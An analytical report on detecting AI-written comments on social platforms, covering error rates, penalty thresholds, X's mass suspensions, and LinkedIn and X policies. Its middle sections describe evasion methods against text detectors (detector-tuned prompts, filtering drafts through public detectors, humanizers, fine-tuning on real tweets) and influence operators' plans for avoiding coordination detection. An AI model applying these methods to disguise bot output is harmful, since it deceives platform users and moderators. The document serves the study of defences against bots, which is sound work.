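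The base rate can change which detector is better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, compared a single detector with a combination of several. At a base rate of 1%, the single detector had a precision of 57% and the combination 13%, because the combination's false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

The false-positive rate also varies between groups of users. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* found that TMR RoBERTa, a freely downloadable detector, flagged 81.4% of human-written Kazakh passages. If people on the imaginary platform wrote 100,000 comments a day in Kazakh, that detector would wrongly flag about 81,000 of them, nearly as many as the first row of the table shows for the whole platform.

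### People who used a model to help

The table counts every flagged AI-written comment as a success, but real people post some of those comments. Suppose 10% of comments are AI-written and bots post one in five of them. The detector would flag 160,000 bot comments and 640,000 comments that people wrote with AI. At a 1% false-positive rate, it would also wrongly flag 90,000 human-written comments. More than four in five flagged comments would come from real people.

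A detector with a lower false-positive rate would still flag the AI-assisted comments. Whether that is a mistake depends on the platform's rules. If the platform bans all AI-written comments, the detector has caught 640,000 violations. If the platform only wants to remove bots, the detector has flagged four comments by people who used AI for every bot comment it caught.

### Which penalties can tolerate mistakes

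Some penalties do much more harm than others when a platform acts on a wrong flag. For each penalty, let k be the harm of applying it wrongly once divided by the benefit of applying it correctly once. The penalty does more good than harm only if precision is above k ÷ (k + 1).

The values of k in the table are invented, and a platform would have to choose its own. The last two columns show the highest false-positive rate acceptable for each penalty if the detector catches 80% of AI text.

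| Penalty | k | Precision needed | Highest false-positive rate, 1% base rate | Highest false-positive rate, 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down-ranking a comment | 1 | 50% | 0.8% | 8.9% |
| Labelling it as AI | 2 | 67% | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| Asking for proof that a person is present | 5 | 83% | 0.16% | 1.8% |
| Deleting the comment | 20 | 95% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Suspending the account | 100 | 99% | 0.008% | 0.09% |

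For suspensions, the base rate and error rates should be measured per account, not per comment. If Pangram's claimed false-positive rate of one in 10,000 held for accounts, it would be slightly too high for suspensions at a 1% base rate but low enough at 10%. Binoculars, which flagged about 15% of old political comments on Reddit, would be too inaccurate for any of these penalties at either base rate.

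LinkedIn has chosen to down-rank comments. A single wrongful down-ranking does little damage, because the comment stays up and followers may still see it. But the author may never find out, so they can't appeal. A platform that down-ranks comments needs to check samples of the down-ranked ones itself, since it can't rely on complaints to find its errors.

Authors can see a label and dispute it. A label that describes the text, without calling the account a bot, is also accurate for AI-assisted comments. But a wrong label can still hurt the author. Isley and colleagues found that admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the study adjusted for quality and for whether GPTZero had flagged the essay. Readers of a casual comment may care less, since the officers were judging applicants for a programme that banned AI.

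Asking users to prove they are human takes most of them a few seconds, but it locks out anyone who can't or won't comply. Deleting a comment removes what the person wrote, often after the conversation has moved on. A suspension can cut someone off from years of contacts, and from income if they sell through their account. Suspending a bot also does more good than deleting one of its comments, because it stops all the later ones. That benefit is already part of k, so a platform that expects a bot to post thousands more comments could choose a value below 100.

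### Checking again before the penalty

A platform can reduce the harm by using the detector only to decide which accounts to check further. In October 2026, X began sending some suspected bots what it calls a liveness check. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that users must submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint scanners. According to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026), "unusual or automated-looking activity" triggers the check, so it may not depend on what the account writes. Reddit also uses checks to verify that users are human.

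*Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) cites a commercial face check from iProov that wrongly rejected 0.14% of genuine users in laboratory tests. Suppose the platform in the first row of the table sent this check to the author of every flagged comment, and each comment had a different author. Of the 99,000 people wrongly flagged, about 140 would fail. If the check also stopped 90% of the bots, the platform would penalise 72,000 bots and about 140 people, a precision of 99.8%.

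This calculation is weakest on people who never finish the check. If 5% of those who could pass gave up, the number of people locked out would rise from 140 to about 5,100, and precision would fall to 93%. A Japanese blogger who writes as Spiegel gave up in October. Spiegel had always used X in a browser, but after being signed out had to confirm being human in the mobile app. Spiegel installed the app on a tablet, was asked for a biometric check, and abandoned the account, which Spiegel couldn't delete without signing in.

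Face checks are also likely to fail more often for some groups. Che notes that the certificate behind the 0.14% figure has no separate results for people with facial differences, such as acid attack survivors. In a survey of adults with facial differences, 58% of those who had tried passport e-gates said the gates worked only sometimes, occasionally or never. India's Supreme Court ordered alternatives to blink-based checks in 2025. A platform that relies on face checks needs another way to verify people whose faces the software rejects.

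The additional check has to use different evidence from the detector. If two detectors each had a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors were independent, requiring both to flag a comment would cut the 99,000 wrong flags to 990. In practice, text detectors tend to make mistakes on the same texts. In Weixin Liang's 2023 test on essays by non-native speakers, seven detectors had an average false-positive rate of 61.3%. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged only about three of the 91 essays. All seven flagged 18, as Schnell notes in *Who Wrote This?* (2026).

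Human reviewers who see only the text don't help much either, since the admissions officers were far less accurate than the software. A reviewer who can also see the account's posting times and devices has new evidence. Schnell similarly argues that teachers learn more by questioning a student about their work than by running the essay through a more confident detector.

### Mistakes that keep hitting the same person

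An average false-positive rate doesn't show how the mistakes are spread across people. Suppose 9.9 million people each post one comment a day and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them. If the errors are random, each person loses three or four comments a year, which most would barely notice. If all the errors instead fall on 2% of those people, the detector still wrongly flags 99,000 comments a day, but 198,000 people lose about half of what they post.

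The usual safeguard of waiting for several flags also fails when errors are concentrated. Suppose the platform penalises an account only after three flags in 20 comments. If errors were random, about 0.1% of people, or roughly 10,000, would reach that limit, but with concentrated errors nearly all of the 198,000 would.

The real error rate probably falls between these extremes, because it depends partly on how a person writes. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a research review, concludes that detection errors are not random and cites evidence that formulaic passages such as literature reviews are especially prone to them. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on academic texts written by non-native English speakers and found false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. Professional editing raised the AI scores from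 some detectors and lowered those from others, so a writer who kept getting flagged could not reliably fix the problem by changing style.

Platforms can limit repeated errors by keeping a record of accounts they have already cleared. Truth Social apparently failed to do this in September 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Truth Social’s Bots Keep Banning Us for Being a Bot* (2026) describes how the platform banned the small news site's account as a bot, then restored it on appeal and blamed a bug. The site posted this explanation at 11:52 a.m. on 7 September, and the platform banned it again at 11:53. Truth Social restored the account the next day with almost the same message. It didn't explain the bug, but the account's behaviour may have triggered the bans, since it mostly posted links to its own stories.

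### X's mistake in March 2026

The best-documented recent mass error happened on X around 12 March 2026, when many users reported that X had suspended them for "inauthentic behaviors". PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, collected complaints from people who said they had only liked posts, reposted or scrolled as usual. Some said that their accounts were private or that they barely posted.

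Nikita Bier, X's head of product, then said that a bug in a new spam filter had falsely flagged some accounts for about 12 hours, and that X had reinstated 99% of them. Neither PiunikaWeb nor Roboin's *A summary of the X account ban wave in March 2026* gives the number of accounts affected. If it was 10,000, 100 people were still locked out, and if it was a million, 10,000 were.

Users described an appeal process that seemed to be fully automated. Some received rejections seconds after they appealed. The notices named offences such as "aggressive and random repost and/or liking" without saying what the account had done. Others received emails saying that X had restored their accounts, but they still couldn't get in. These reports come from the users themselves, some of whom may have broken the rules. The bug can't explain one of the complaints, because X had suspended that account, which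 had 249,000 followers, more than four months earlier.

Bier's statement is the only evidence of the cause, and it doesn't identify the bug or the signals the filter used. Nothing shows that a text detector was involved. The notices cited liking, reposting and following, and a text detector would have had little to score on accounts that barely posted. The episode shows that a faulty filter can suspend people before the company corrects it, and that appeals may not help them in the meantime, but it isn't evidence of how accurate text detectors are.

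X suspends so many accounts that even rare mistakes would affect a lot of people. It told the UK Parliament that it suspended about 800 million accounts for spam and manipulation in 2024, according to Roboin. If one in 1,000 of those was a mistake, X wrongly suspended 800,000 accounts that year. In April 2026, according to Social Media Today, Bier said X was suspending 208 bot accounts a minute, which is about 300,000 a day.

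Users complained about later crackdowns too. Developments Today's *X is suspending bots at scale* summarises a WIRED report that the April suspensions also hit accounts run by people, and notes that X hadn't disclosed how many. In May, PiunikaWeb reported that an anti-spam update was blocking users, one of whom thought it mainly affected very active accounts. In September, *Xで偽装行為を理由に凍結祭りが発生、時間経過で解除の報告も（2026年9月）* (Funaki, 2026) described another wave of suspensions in Japan. It seemed to hit fans who swap merchandise especially hard, possibly because they send many similar messages to strangers, as spammers do. X hadn't explained those suspensions when Funaki wrote.

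## How cheap is evasion, and do bot operators attempt it?

Most of the error rates so far are for AI text that nobody tried to disguise. A bot operator can try to fool a detector by giving the model better instructions, running its output through a rewriting tool, or training a model on real posts. Pangram won't score texts under 50 words, so an operator can evade it just by keeping comments shorter than that.

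### Telling the model to sound human

Asking a chatbot to write like a person is easy, but it can make the text easier to detect. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) asked Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to make machine-written text sound more human. The model used a wider range of verbs, and the classifier they were testing caught the result more easily. That classifier also flagged 76.3% of formal human writing, so a better one might give different results.

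*Detecting the Machine* (2026), a comparison of many detectors, found the same effect when a small model lightly rewrote ChatGPT's text. The small model seems to have added its own habits to ChatGPT's. A second rewrite did help evasion. The share of AI texts flagged by DistilBERT, a small classifier, fell from 99.5% to 67.5%. But on one of the two test sets, no detector's AUC dropped below 0.857, so the rewritten texts still tended to score higher than human ones. A platform could catch some of the missed texts by lowering its threshold and accepting more false positives.

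Instructions are much better at evading detection when someone tunes them against a detector. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) had software repeatedly revise a rewriting prompt to get past a chosen detector. Pangram caught 96.0% of AI-written scientific abstracts made with an ordinary prompt and 27.0% of those made with a tuned one. The tuned abstracts generally kept the content of the originals. Ren and colleagues point out that this tuning requires only the ability to submit text and read the verdict, which any customer of a detector has.

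An operator can also use a public detector as a filter and post only the drafts that pass. Suppose each draft had an independent 10% chance of passing Pangram. The operator would need ten drafts per comment on average. At the 2025 price of about 0.16 cents per short text, scanning would cost about 1.6 cents per comment. For an account posting 100 comments a day, that is a trivial $1.60 a day, but a thousand such accounts would cost $1,600 a day.

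In its June 2026 audit, Indicator looked for Pangram's weak points by hand. Early trials showed that Pangram tended to accept AI text as human if it rhymed or repeated itself. The auditor then wrote 588 texts to exploit that weakness, and Pangram labelled 86% of them human. This is close to a worst case, and few comments rhyme. Slightly changing the word order in a short passage could also reverse Pangram's verdict, which matters more for comments. The auditor tested 2,154 samples in all and was still "relatively impressed" by how well Pangram withstood the attacks.

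Some operators will get past a detector without trying, because they switch their bots to a new model before the vendor has retrained the detector. Ren and colleagues found that Pangram was near-perfect on older models, but after OpenAI released GPT-5.4, it labelled only 34% of the new model's output as AI-written or AI-assisted.

### Paying for a rewrite

Humanizers are tools that rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human-written. *Triospect* (2026), a paper on detection, lists 16 commercial ones. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested one, Undetectable AI, on three AI rewrites of each of 642 research abstracts. Before humanizing, the detector Pangram missed 14–19% of the rewrites and the detector GPTZero missed 38–44%. Afterwards, both missed at least 96%.

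*IdeaLens* (October 2026), a paper about detecting AI ideas in long-form writing, reported nearly the opposite result. It tested the newer Pangram 4 on 3,592 attacked or humanized texts from an existing collection. Pangram caught 94.9% of them, compared with 100% of the unaltered versions. Its detection rate fell by an average of 4.9 points across seven evaluations that included attacks. Inserting invisible characters hardly worked, since Pangram still caught 99.6% of those texts.

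The two results differ partly because humanizers and detectors both keep changing. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) uses data from a public leaderboard that runs 11 commercial humanizers on the same 33 AI-written texts each month and scores the output with seven commercial detectors. In October 2026, the average probability the detectors gave that a text was human-written ranged from 0.13 to 0.96, depending on the humanizer. Undetectable AI, which had beaten Pangram and GPTZero in the study of abstracts, scored lowest, though the two tests used different texts and settings. Detector makers may also have trained on its output, which Ren and colleagues say they can do once a humanizer is publicly available.

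Nine of the 11 tools still averaged 0.60 or more, so an operator who checked the leaderboard could easily find one that works. But operators may need to reconsider their choice every few months, and one who buys the wrong tool may not find out until the platform removes the accounts.

Humanizers also damage the text. Wang and colleagues found that each of the 11 tools they tested changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35–65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the changes were to quoted phrases, which can be reworded without making the text false. Counting only numbers and names, 10 of the 11 tools still made changes in at least 20% of documents. Wrong numbers or names would hurt a scammer whose comment has to give the right price or company, but would hardly matter to a bot that posts generic praise.

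An operator can also avoid the subscription fee by downloading a free humanizer. Wang and colleagues tested one with 12 billion parameters against four detectors, each set to wrongly flag 5% of human passages. The detectors missed an average of about 73% of its rewrites. The best detector, a general-purpose model called Jev that the researchers asked who had produced the text, caught 57%, while Binoculars caught 8%. Heavily compressed versions of the humanizer, which need much less memory, evaded detection just as well. The four detectors did not include Pangram or GPTZero.

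### Training a model on real tweets

The evidence most relevant to social platforms comes from *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025), a study from the National Research Council of Canada. The researchers took the perspective of someone running a fake grassroots campaign. They assumed this person would want posts that looked natural on the platform, but did not assume the person was thinking about detectors.

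The study used 11,000 human tweets from before March 2022 on 11 contentious topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. GPT-4o summarized the topic and stance of each tweet, and a model then wrote a casual tweet from the summary. Models also paraphrased the original tweets and generated variations on them. Four models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, produced 505,159 AI tweets.

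They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 800 or 2,000 tweets from 2019 about random topics. This cost between 3 cents and $26 per model and took between ten minutes and three hours.

Before fine-tuning, the models wrote longer tweets than people do and used far more emojis. Fine-tuning nearly removed both differences. The table shows how often two detectors correctly classified tweets from a mix that was half human and half AI, so guessing would score 50%. One detector is GPTZero, in the version customers get. The other is a RoBERTa classifier that Dawkins and colleagues trained on tweets from the same model whose tweets it had to detect. No platform could do that with a bot operator's private model.

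| Model that wrote the tweets | GPTZero | RoBERTa, trained on that model's tweets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 800 tweets | 50.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets | 49.4% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.2% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets | 49.9% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82.2% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets | 49.8% | 83.8% |

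GPTZero detected ordinary GPT-4o tweets remarkably well for such short texts, but it did no better than chance on output from any of the fine-tuned models. The other ready-made detectors, including Binoculars, never scored above 61% on fine-tuned output.

People also struggled to tell AI tweets from human ones. Dawkins and colleagues recruited 250 people online to judge whether tweets came from a person or a machine. The participants were right 61.2% of the time when the AI tweets came from ordinary GPT-4o and 53.9% when they came from the fine-tuned version.

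A platform might fine-tune its own models, generate tweets with them and train a detector on the result. Dawkins and colleagues tested a version of this that favored the defender, whose model differed from the attacker's only in how many tweets it had trained on. For one of the small Llama models, accuracy dropped from 86.4% to 78.2%. Detectors trained on text from ordinary chatbots were at most 56% accurate on tweets from any fine-tuned model.

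Account-level detection could still work even with the 71.6% figure. If scores follow equally wide bell curves, that figure corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations between human and AI tweets. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector with that gap would catch only about 12% of AI tweets one at a time, but about 91% of AI accounts after 20 tweets each, assuming the same correlation of 0.05 as in the earlier table. Combining tweets only helps if the detector's scores for human and AI tweets differ at least slightly, so it wouldn't help GPTZero with the fine-tuned tweets, where its verdicts were close to chance.

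These results are for one commercial detector in 2025, on English tweets, and don't include Pangram. Ren and colleagues cite a separate 2025 study in which Pangram caught only 3% of text from models fine-tuned to match a particular author's style. Fine-tuning therefore looks like the most reliable way to evade a detector, and its cost hardly grows with the size of the operation, because one tuned model can write for any number of accounts. It takes some technical skill, though OpenAI's online service handled the work for the two OpenAI models.

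### How Fox8 gave itself away

Yang and Menczer studied 1,140 Twitter bots, which they called the Fox8 botnet after one of the websites it promoted. The bots sometimes sent ChatGPT instructions that broke OpenAI's rules. ChatGPT refused, usually in a sentence that began by identifying itself as an AI language model, and the software posted the refusal as a tweet.

Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. Most were harmless. In a sample of 100 accounts, 76 probably belonged to people sharing something ChatGPT had told them. Some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, so Yang and Menczer collected every account that did so.

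The botnet's recent tweets contained 1,205 of these slips, about one per account. Four in five were refusals to write something harmful or hateful. Another 12% came from requests ChatGPT couldn't carry out, such as looking at a particular tweet to reply to it. In one tweet, a bot described itself as an AI language model while encouraging people to spread good vibes.

A filter that blocked any tweet containing that phrase would have prevented nearly all of this, but the operator didn't add one. Yang and Menczer called Fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg" and predicted that future operators would filter out such messages or use open models that don't refuse. A search for that phrase today would find only operators who have taken neither precaution.

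### X's sweep in July 2026

X caught a much larger group three years later. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) reported on 25 July that the company had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* collected the updates that Bier, X's head of product, posted during the campaign.

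According to Bier, most of the accounts posted generic commentary about artificial intelligence so that their owners could build a following and then get paid by AI companies to promote their products. Bier said 99.99% of spam on X is economically motivated. That figure looks too high, because a month later X reported finding 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, some of which had posted against AI data centres, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*.

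Some spammers had been generating replies with Grok, X's own chatbot. Bier said that X had blocked this method the day before. Grok was a poor choice for avoiding detection, because the company that makes it also runs X and could in principle compare Grok's output with the posted replies.

Bier described a few more careful spammers who had been changing their methods for six months, including one who had switched 40 times, each time after X blocked the previous method. Bier said X now responds to a new method in 12 to 18 hours, whereas the old Twitter let such problems go on for months. If X had been that fast throughout, 40 methods would have given the spammer 20 to 30 days of activity in half a year. X was probably slower at first, so the real total may be higher.

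Bier identified this spammer by a stock line, "This guy is a great trader", followed by an emoji pointing down. The spammer apparently kept a recognizable message while changing technique many times to get around whatever X was blocking, which may not have included the wording.

### What OpenAI sees

Companies that make language models can read bot operators' instructions as well as the finished comments. OpenAI publishes the most detail. The June 2025 edition of its regular report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, covers ten cases, including a comment-spamming operation apparently based in the Philippines.

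In 2026 OpenAI described several operations that requested comments in bulk. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One asked for short comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The other often requested large batches of comments with a tight character limit and a colloquial tone. That tone makes a fake person more convincing and might also lower a detector's score, though OpenAI doesn't suggest that the group chose it to evade detectors.

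The first group also used ChatGPT to edit its own work reports. One report about Facebook recommended building believable personas around daily life, keeping backup accounts, and separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook wouldn't notice they were coordinated. The operators had studied Facebook's defences closely and planned around account-level detection, but OpenAI doesn't mention any plan to disguise AI-written text.

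*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar case. Operators generated posts and replies for Substack, X, LinkedIn, Facebook and Telegram to promote a supposed think tank. They told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian, but OpenAI doesn't report any instruction to remove signs that a machine wrote the text. The operators seem to have thought that being recognized as Russian was the bigger risk.

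These operators may have been right to give text detectors little thought. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that posts from the same AI-generated batch could get tens of thousands of views or almost none, and attributes most of the difference to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. For operators like these, an established account matters far more than any one comment, so it makes sense that they focus on protecting accounts.

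OpenAI can see only part of what operators do. The same report describes a Chinese operation, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, that also ran models on its own machines, where no model maker can monitor their use. OpenAI's October edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an operation that Anthropic had exposed to one that OpenAI had banned the year before, so operators move between companies. If one of them put ChatGPT's output through a humanizer elsewhere, OpenAI might never know.

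### An experiment that moderators missed

In one well-documented case, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-generated comments on r/changemyview from November 2024 to March 2025 to test whether a language model could change people's minds. The Reddit community has 3.8 million members, and people post there to invite others to argue against their opinions. The researchers later disclosed the experiment themselves.

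404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the experiment's accounts used invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. To make the arguments more effective, a second model guessed the age, race, gender, location and politics of the people the accounts replied to from their posting history. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reported more than 1,700 comments and, in its headline, the claim that they were three to six times as persuasive as human ones.

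The moderators learned about the experiment when the researchers contacted them as "part of a disclosure step" (Ho, 2025). Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, says in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that the company didn't know about the experiment until afterwards either. In a public statement, he adds that Reddit had been "able to detect many of these fake accounts". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but that the lead researcher had received a warning.

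Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers reviewed each comment before posting it, so these were not strictly bot comments. But the review was meant to prevent harm, and a bot could have posted much the same text without it.

Posting volume exposed the LinkedIn account praising A/B testing, but it probably didn't give away any of the accounts in the Reddit experiment. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reports 13 accounts, though other reports say dozens. With 13 accounts, 1,700 comments over four months is about one a day from each. The text might have given them away, because an account with 130 comments, many of them presumably long enough to argue a point, is nearly ideal material for account-level detection, provided that the site runs a detector. Readers and volunteer moderators failed to recognize what was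 going on. Reddit did catch many of the accounts, if Lee is right, but the researchers still kept posting for four months. We can't tell whether a text detector would have stopped them sooner.

### Why the bots on record look careless

Fox8 posted its language model's refusals, and some of the July spammers generated their replies with Grok. These cases don't show that most operators are lazy or that a detector would catch most of them, because we mostly learn about the operators who got caught. Suppose half of all operators are careless, and platforms catch 50% of the careless ones but only 5% of the careful ones. Then 91% of the caught operators would be careless. These numbers are invented, but any record based on caught operators has this bias.

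OpenAI's cases are less affected by this bias, because the company found these operators through their use of ChatGPT, whether or not their comments would have fooled a detector. None of the three 2026 reports describes an attempt to disguise AI text as human. Some bias remains, since the most careful operators may run a model on their own computers instead, but these cases are better evidence than Fox8.

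Also, few operators have had a reason to beat text detectors, because few platforms are known to remove accounts based on a detector's result. Operators do respond to the rules that platforms enforce. The Chinese group kept backup accounts because Facebook looks for coordination, and X's persistent spammer changed methods because X kept blocking them. The absence of disguised text in these cases is therefore weak evidence of laziness, or of what operators would do if platforms began to screen for AI text.

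### Would screening still pay once operators adapt?

A platform that introduces text screening will probably catch many bots at first and fewer later as operators adapt. The lasting benefit depends on how many operators adapt and how much money and effort it takes them.

Evasion costs little for anyone running a large network. A $26 fine-tuned model shared by a thousand accounts costs less than 3 cents per account. But evasion also takes skill and regular attention, because detectors change and a humanizer that worked in one test may fail in the next. Small operators who bought a ready-made reply tool to promote a newsletter may decide it isn't worth the trouble. If half of the bots stayed undisguised and the detector caught 80% of those, the platform would still remove 40% of all bots.

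But the detector would still wrongly flag as many people as before, because people like the sales manager who pastes in ChatGPT's congratulations have no reason to use a humanizer. In the earlier example of a platform with 10 million comments a day, bots posted about 18% of the flagged comments. If half of the bots disguised their text, that share would fall to about 10%.

Ren and colleagues argue that bot operators have the advantage because they can respond to each detector after its release. A vendor leaves a published detector unchanged until the next version, and in the meantime anyone can adjust their text until it passes. When the vendor retrains the detector, evaders adjust again.

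Screening could also make the remaining bots worse for other users. Operators who fine-tune a model to get past a detector also end up with comments that people can't recognize as bot-written, so readers would report fewer of them. Today's clumsy bots, which ask a bland question under every post, are easy to ignore.

But a platform doesn't have to give operators the feedback that a vendor does. It can keep its detector private, so that nobody can test drafts on it, and down-rank comments without telling the author. An operator would then have to infer which comments had failed from falling view counts, which vary for many other reasons. Removing accounts in large batches, as X did in July, also reveals less than banning each one as soon as it is caught. The drawback is that honest users can't object to down-ranking they don't know about.

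Disguised wording also does nothing to hide an account's device, network address or posting times. The Chinese group's plans show that operators work on hiding those as well, but each one takes more effort. Text screening is more worthwhile as one signal among several than as the only test, since an operator then has to beat all of them at once.

Ren and colleagues also propose training a detector after evaders have disguised their text. Their method uses a sample of known human text and a batch of new, unlabelled text that may contain anything. It trains a classifier to accept all of the known human text and as little of the new batch as possible. The classifier also has to accept genuine comments in the batch, because they resemble the known human text. Disguised AI text tends to share patterns of its own, because many people use the same models and humanizers, so the classifier learns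 to separate it without labelled examples of AI text. This method caught 93.3% of the disguised abstracts, compared with 27.0% for Pangram. Training takes about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor, so a platform could repeat it daily.

Platforms seem well placed to use this method, since they receive huge batches of new text and hold years of comments from before ChatGPT. But old comments are a risky reference because people's writing changes. When Ren and colleagues trained an existing estimator on abstracts from 2010, it estimated that AI had written 15.1% of the sentences in abstracts from 2020, when the true share was practically zero. Slang on social platforms changes faster than scientific prose, so the software could count new human habits as AI writing. A platform would need a steady supply of recent comments that it knows people wrote, and Ren and colleagues warn that such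 text is expensive to get. They also tested abstracts rather than comments, and they don't consider the method a permanent solution.

X's experience offers a little evidence about how many operators would adapt. X removed 42,000 accounts in one campaign, and Bier mentioned "a few" spammers who kept changing their methods. If operators responded to text screening the same way, most would fail to keep up. Companies that sell reply tools could change that, because they want to keep their customers and have the skill to build evasion into their software. An update with a fine-tuned model or humanizer would then reach every customer, including those who wouldn't have looked for one themselves.

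## What do the platforms do today?

LinkedIn judges comments partly by their wording, X mainly by whether software posted them, and Reddit by whether a person runs the account. A sales manager who pastes in a congratulatory comment written by ChatGPT could lose reach on LinkedIn but would break no sitewide rule on Reddit. X allows the same comment if the manager posts it manually.

### LinkedIn

At the start of 2026, LinkedIn moved against tools that automate comments. Srishti warns in *LinkedIn Rolls Out AI Feed Ranking and Moves to Stop Automated Comments* that LinkedIn may restrict accounts that use tools that inject scripts into the site. These tools run in the user's browser, where they can type and click for them. Enforcing this rule doesn't require a text detector, because the evidence is in how the comment is posted.

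On 20 May, Laura Lorenzetti, a LinkedIn vice president, announced that the company would also act on posts and comments based on what they say. Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop* lists the targets as generic AI-written posts and comments, automation tools, and attention-bait videos. According to AlternativeTo's *LinkedIn implements new detection measures to combat AI content and fake profiles*, LinkedIn built the detection systems with its editorial team. The systems check for patterns such as the "it's not X, it's Y" construction.

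PYMNTS's *LinkedIn Is Done Hosting Content Nobody Wrote* reports that LinkedIn is also targeting replies that merely summarise the post above them. That description fits the account that praised posts about A/B testing in the posts' own words. Lorenzetti said it was fine to use AI as a writing aid, as long as the result reflects the author's own views.

LinkedIn stops recommending posts it flags but doesn't delete them, so the author's direct connections can still see them. This penalty makes less sense for comments, because readers find them under someone else's post. LinkedIn presumably shows flagged comments lower in the thread or to fewer people.

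The Next Web, a technology news site, reports LinkedIn's claim that in early tests the system correctly flagged generic content 94% of the time. The company gave no false-positive figures, and the 94% could mean several things. Suppose that 2,500 of 10,000 comments are generic:

- If 94% is the true-positive rate, the system catches 2,350 of them and misses 150. It could still wrongly flag any number of the other 7,500.
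- If 94% is the precision, six in every 100 flagged comments are mistakes, but the system might miss most of the generic ones.
- If 94% is the share of all comments judged correctly, there are 600 mistakes. Even if all 600 were wrong flags, 2,500 of the 3,100 flagged comments, or 81%, would be generic.

In the earlier example, down-ranking a comment required 50% precision and suspending an account required 99%. Under the first reading, LinkedIn's system would be good enough for down-ranking even if its false-positive rate were as high as 31%. Under the second, it would be good enough for down-ranking but not for suspensions.

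LinkedIn also counts mistakes differently from Pangram. If a person types "Great insight, thanks for sharing!" without any help, flagging the comment as AI would be a mistake for Pangram, but LinkedIn could count the flag as correct because the comment is generic. LinkedIn therefore doesn't need to know whether a person or AI wrote a comment, but it does have to decide which comments are worth reading. Its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, admits that "slop is hard to define and the definition changes".

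Srinivasan made that remark on 30 July, when LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" button to the options menu on posts. LinkedIn uses the clicks to tune its models. Rogelberg reports that more than a million people clicked the button in the first two weeks. That is less than 0.1% of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion registered users, but it is a large number of labels for training a classifier.

Those labels may be unreliable. In the Canadian study of fine-tuned tweets, people identified ordinary GPT-4o tweets correctly only 61.2% of the time, and some users will click the button on posts they just dislike. As described, the button appears on posts, so it may not help much with screening comments.

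According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Srinivasan said the tool would also tell authors when their post sounds "inauthentic". Honest writers would then learn why few people saw a post and could revise it. Bot operators could do the same, so the warning would make down-ranking less secret and easier to evade.

Srinivasan said LinkedIn blocks hundreds of thousands of automated slop comments a day and had prevented billions of "other automation attempts" in the previous couple of months. Most of those billions must be other activity, such as mass posting, rather than comment attempts as the article's headline says. Even 900,000 blocked comments a day would come to only about 54 million in two months.

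In August, Srinivasan reported that content LinkedIn classifies as AI slop was getting 40% fewer views than a few weeks earlier. This is the only published result of LinkedIn's measures, and it depends on LinkedIn's own classifier. If people kept posting empty advice but stopped using phrases like "it's not X, it's Y", the classifier might miss more of it, and the figure would improve even though the feed had not.

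Outside data can't show whether AI text's share of views on LinkedIn has fallen. If AI text made up 42% of what people see there, which was GPTZero's figure for July, cutting views of all of it by 40% would lower the share to about 30%. GPTZero's overall figure has stayed at 18–19% since July, but it combines five platforms, so rises elsewhere could hide a fall on LinkedIn. LinkedIn also accepts AI-written posts that contain original ideas, which GPTZero would still flag.

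### X

X's rules are mostly about automation. In February 2026, Nikita Bier, its head of product, said that X would probably suspend any account, and all associated accounts, "if a human is not tapping on the screen". According to Social Media Today, this applied even to people who were only experimenting. Bier advised anyone with an AI agent to wait before connecting it, or to use the official API if it was critical.

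Suspending associated accounts makes running a network of bots riskier, since one mistake can expose all of them. It also makes false positives more harmful. If X wrongly flags a freelancer who manages accounts for five clients, it might suspend the clients' accounts too, depending on how it defines "associated".

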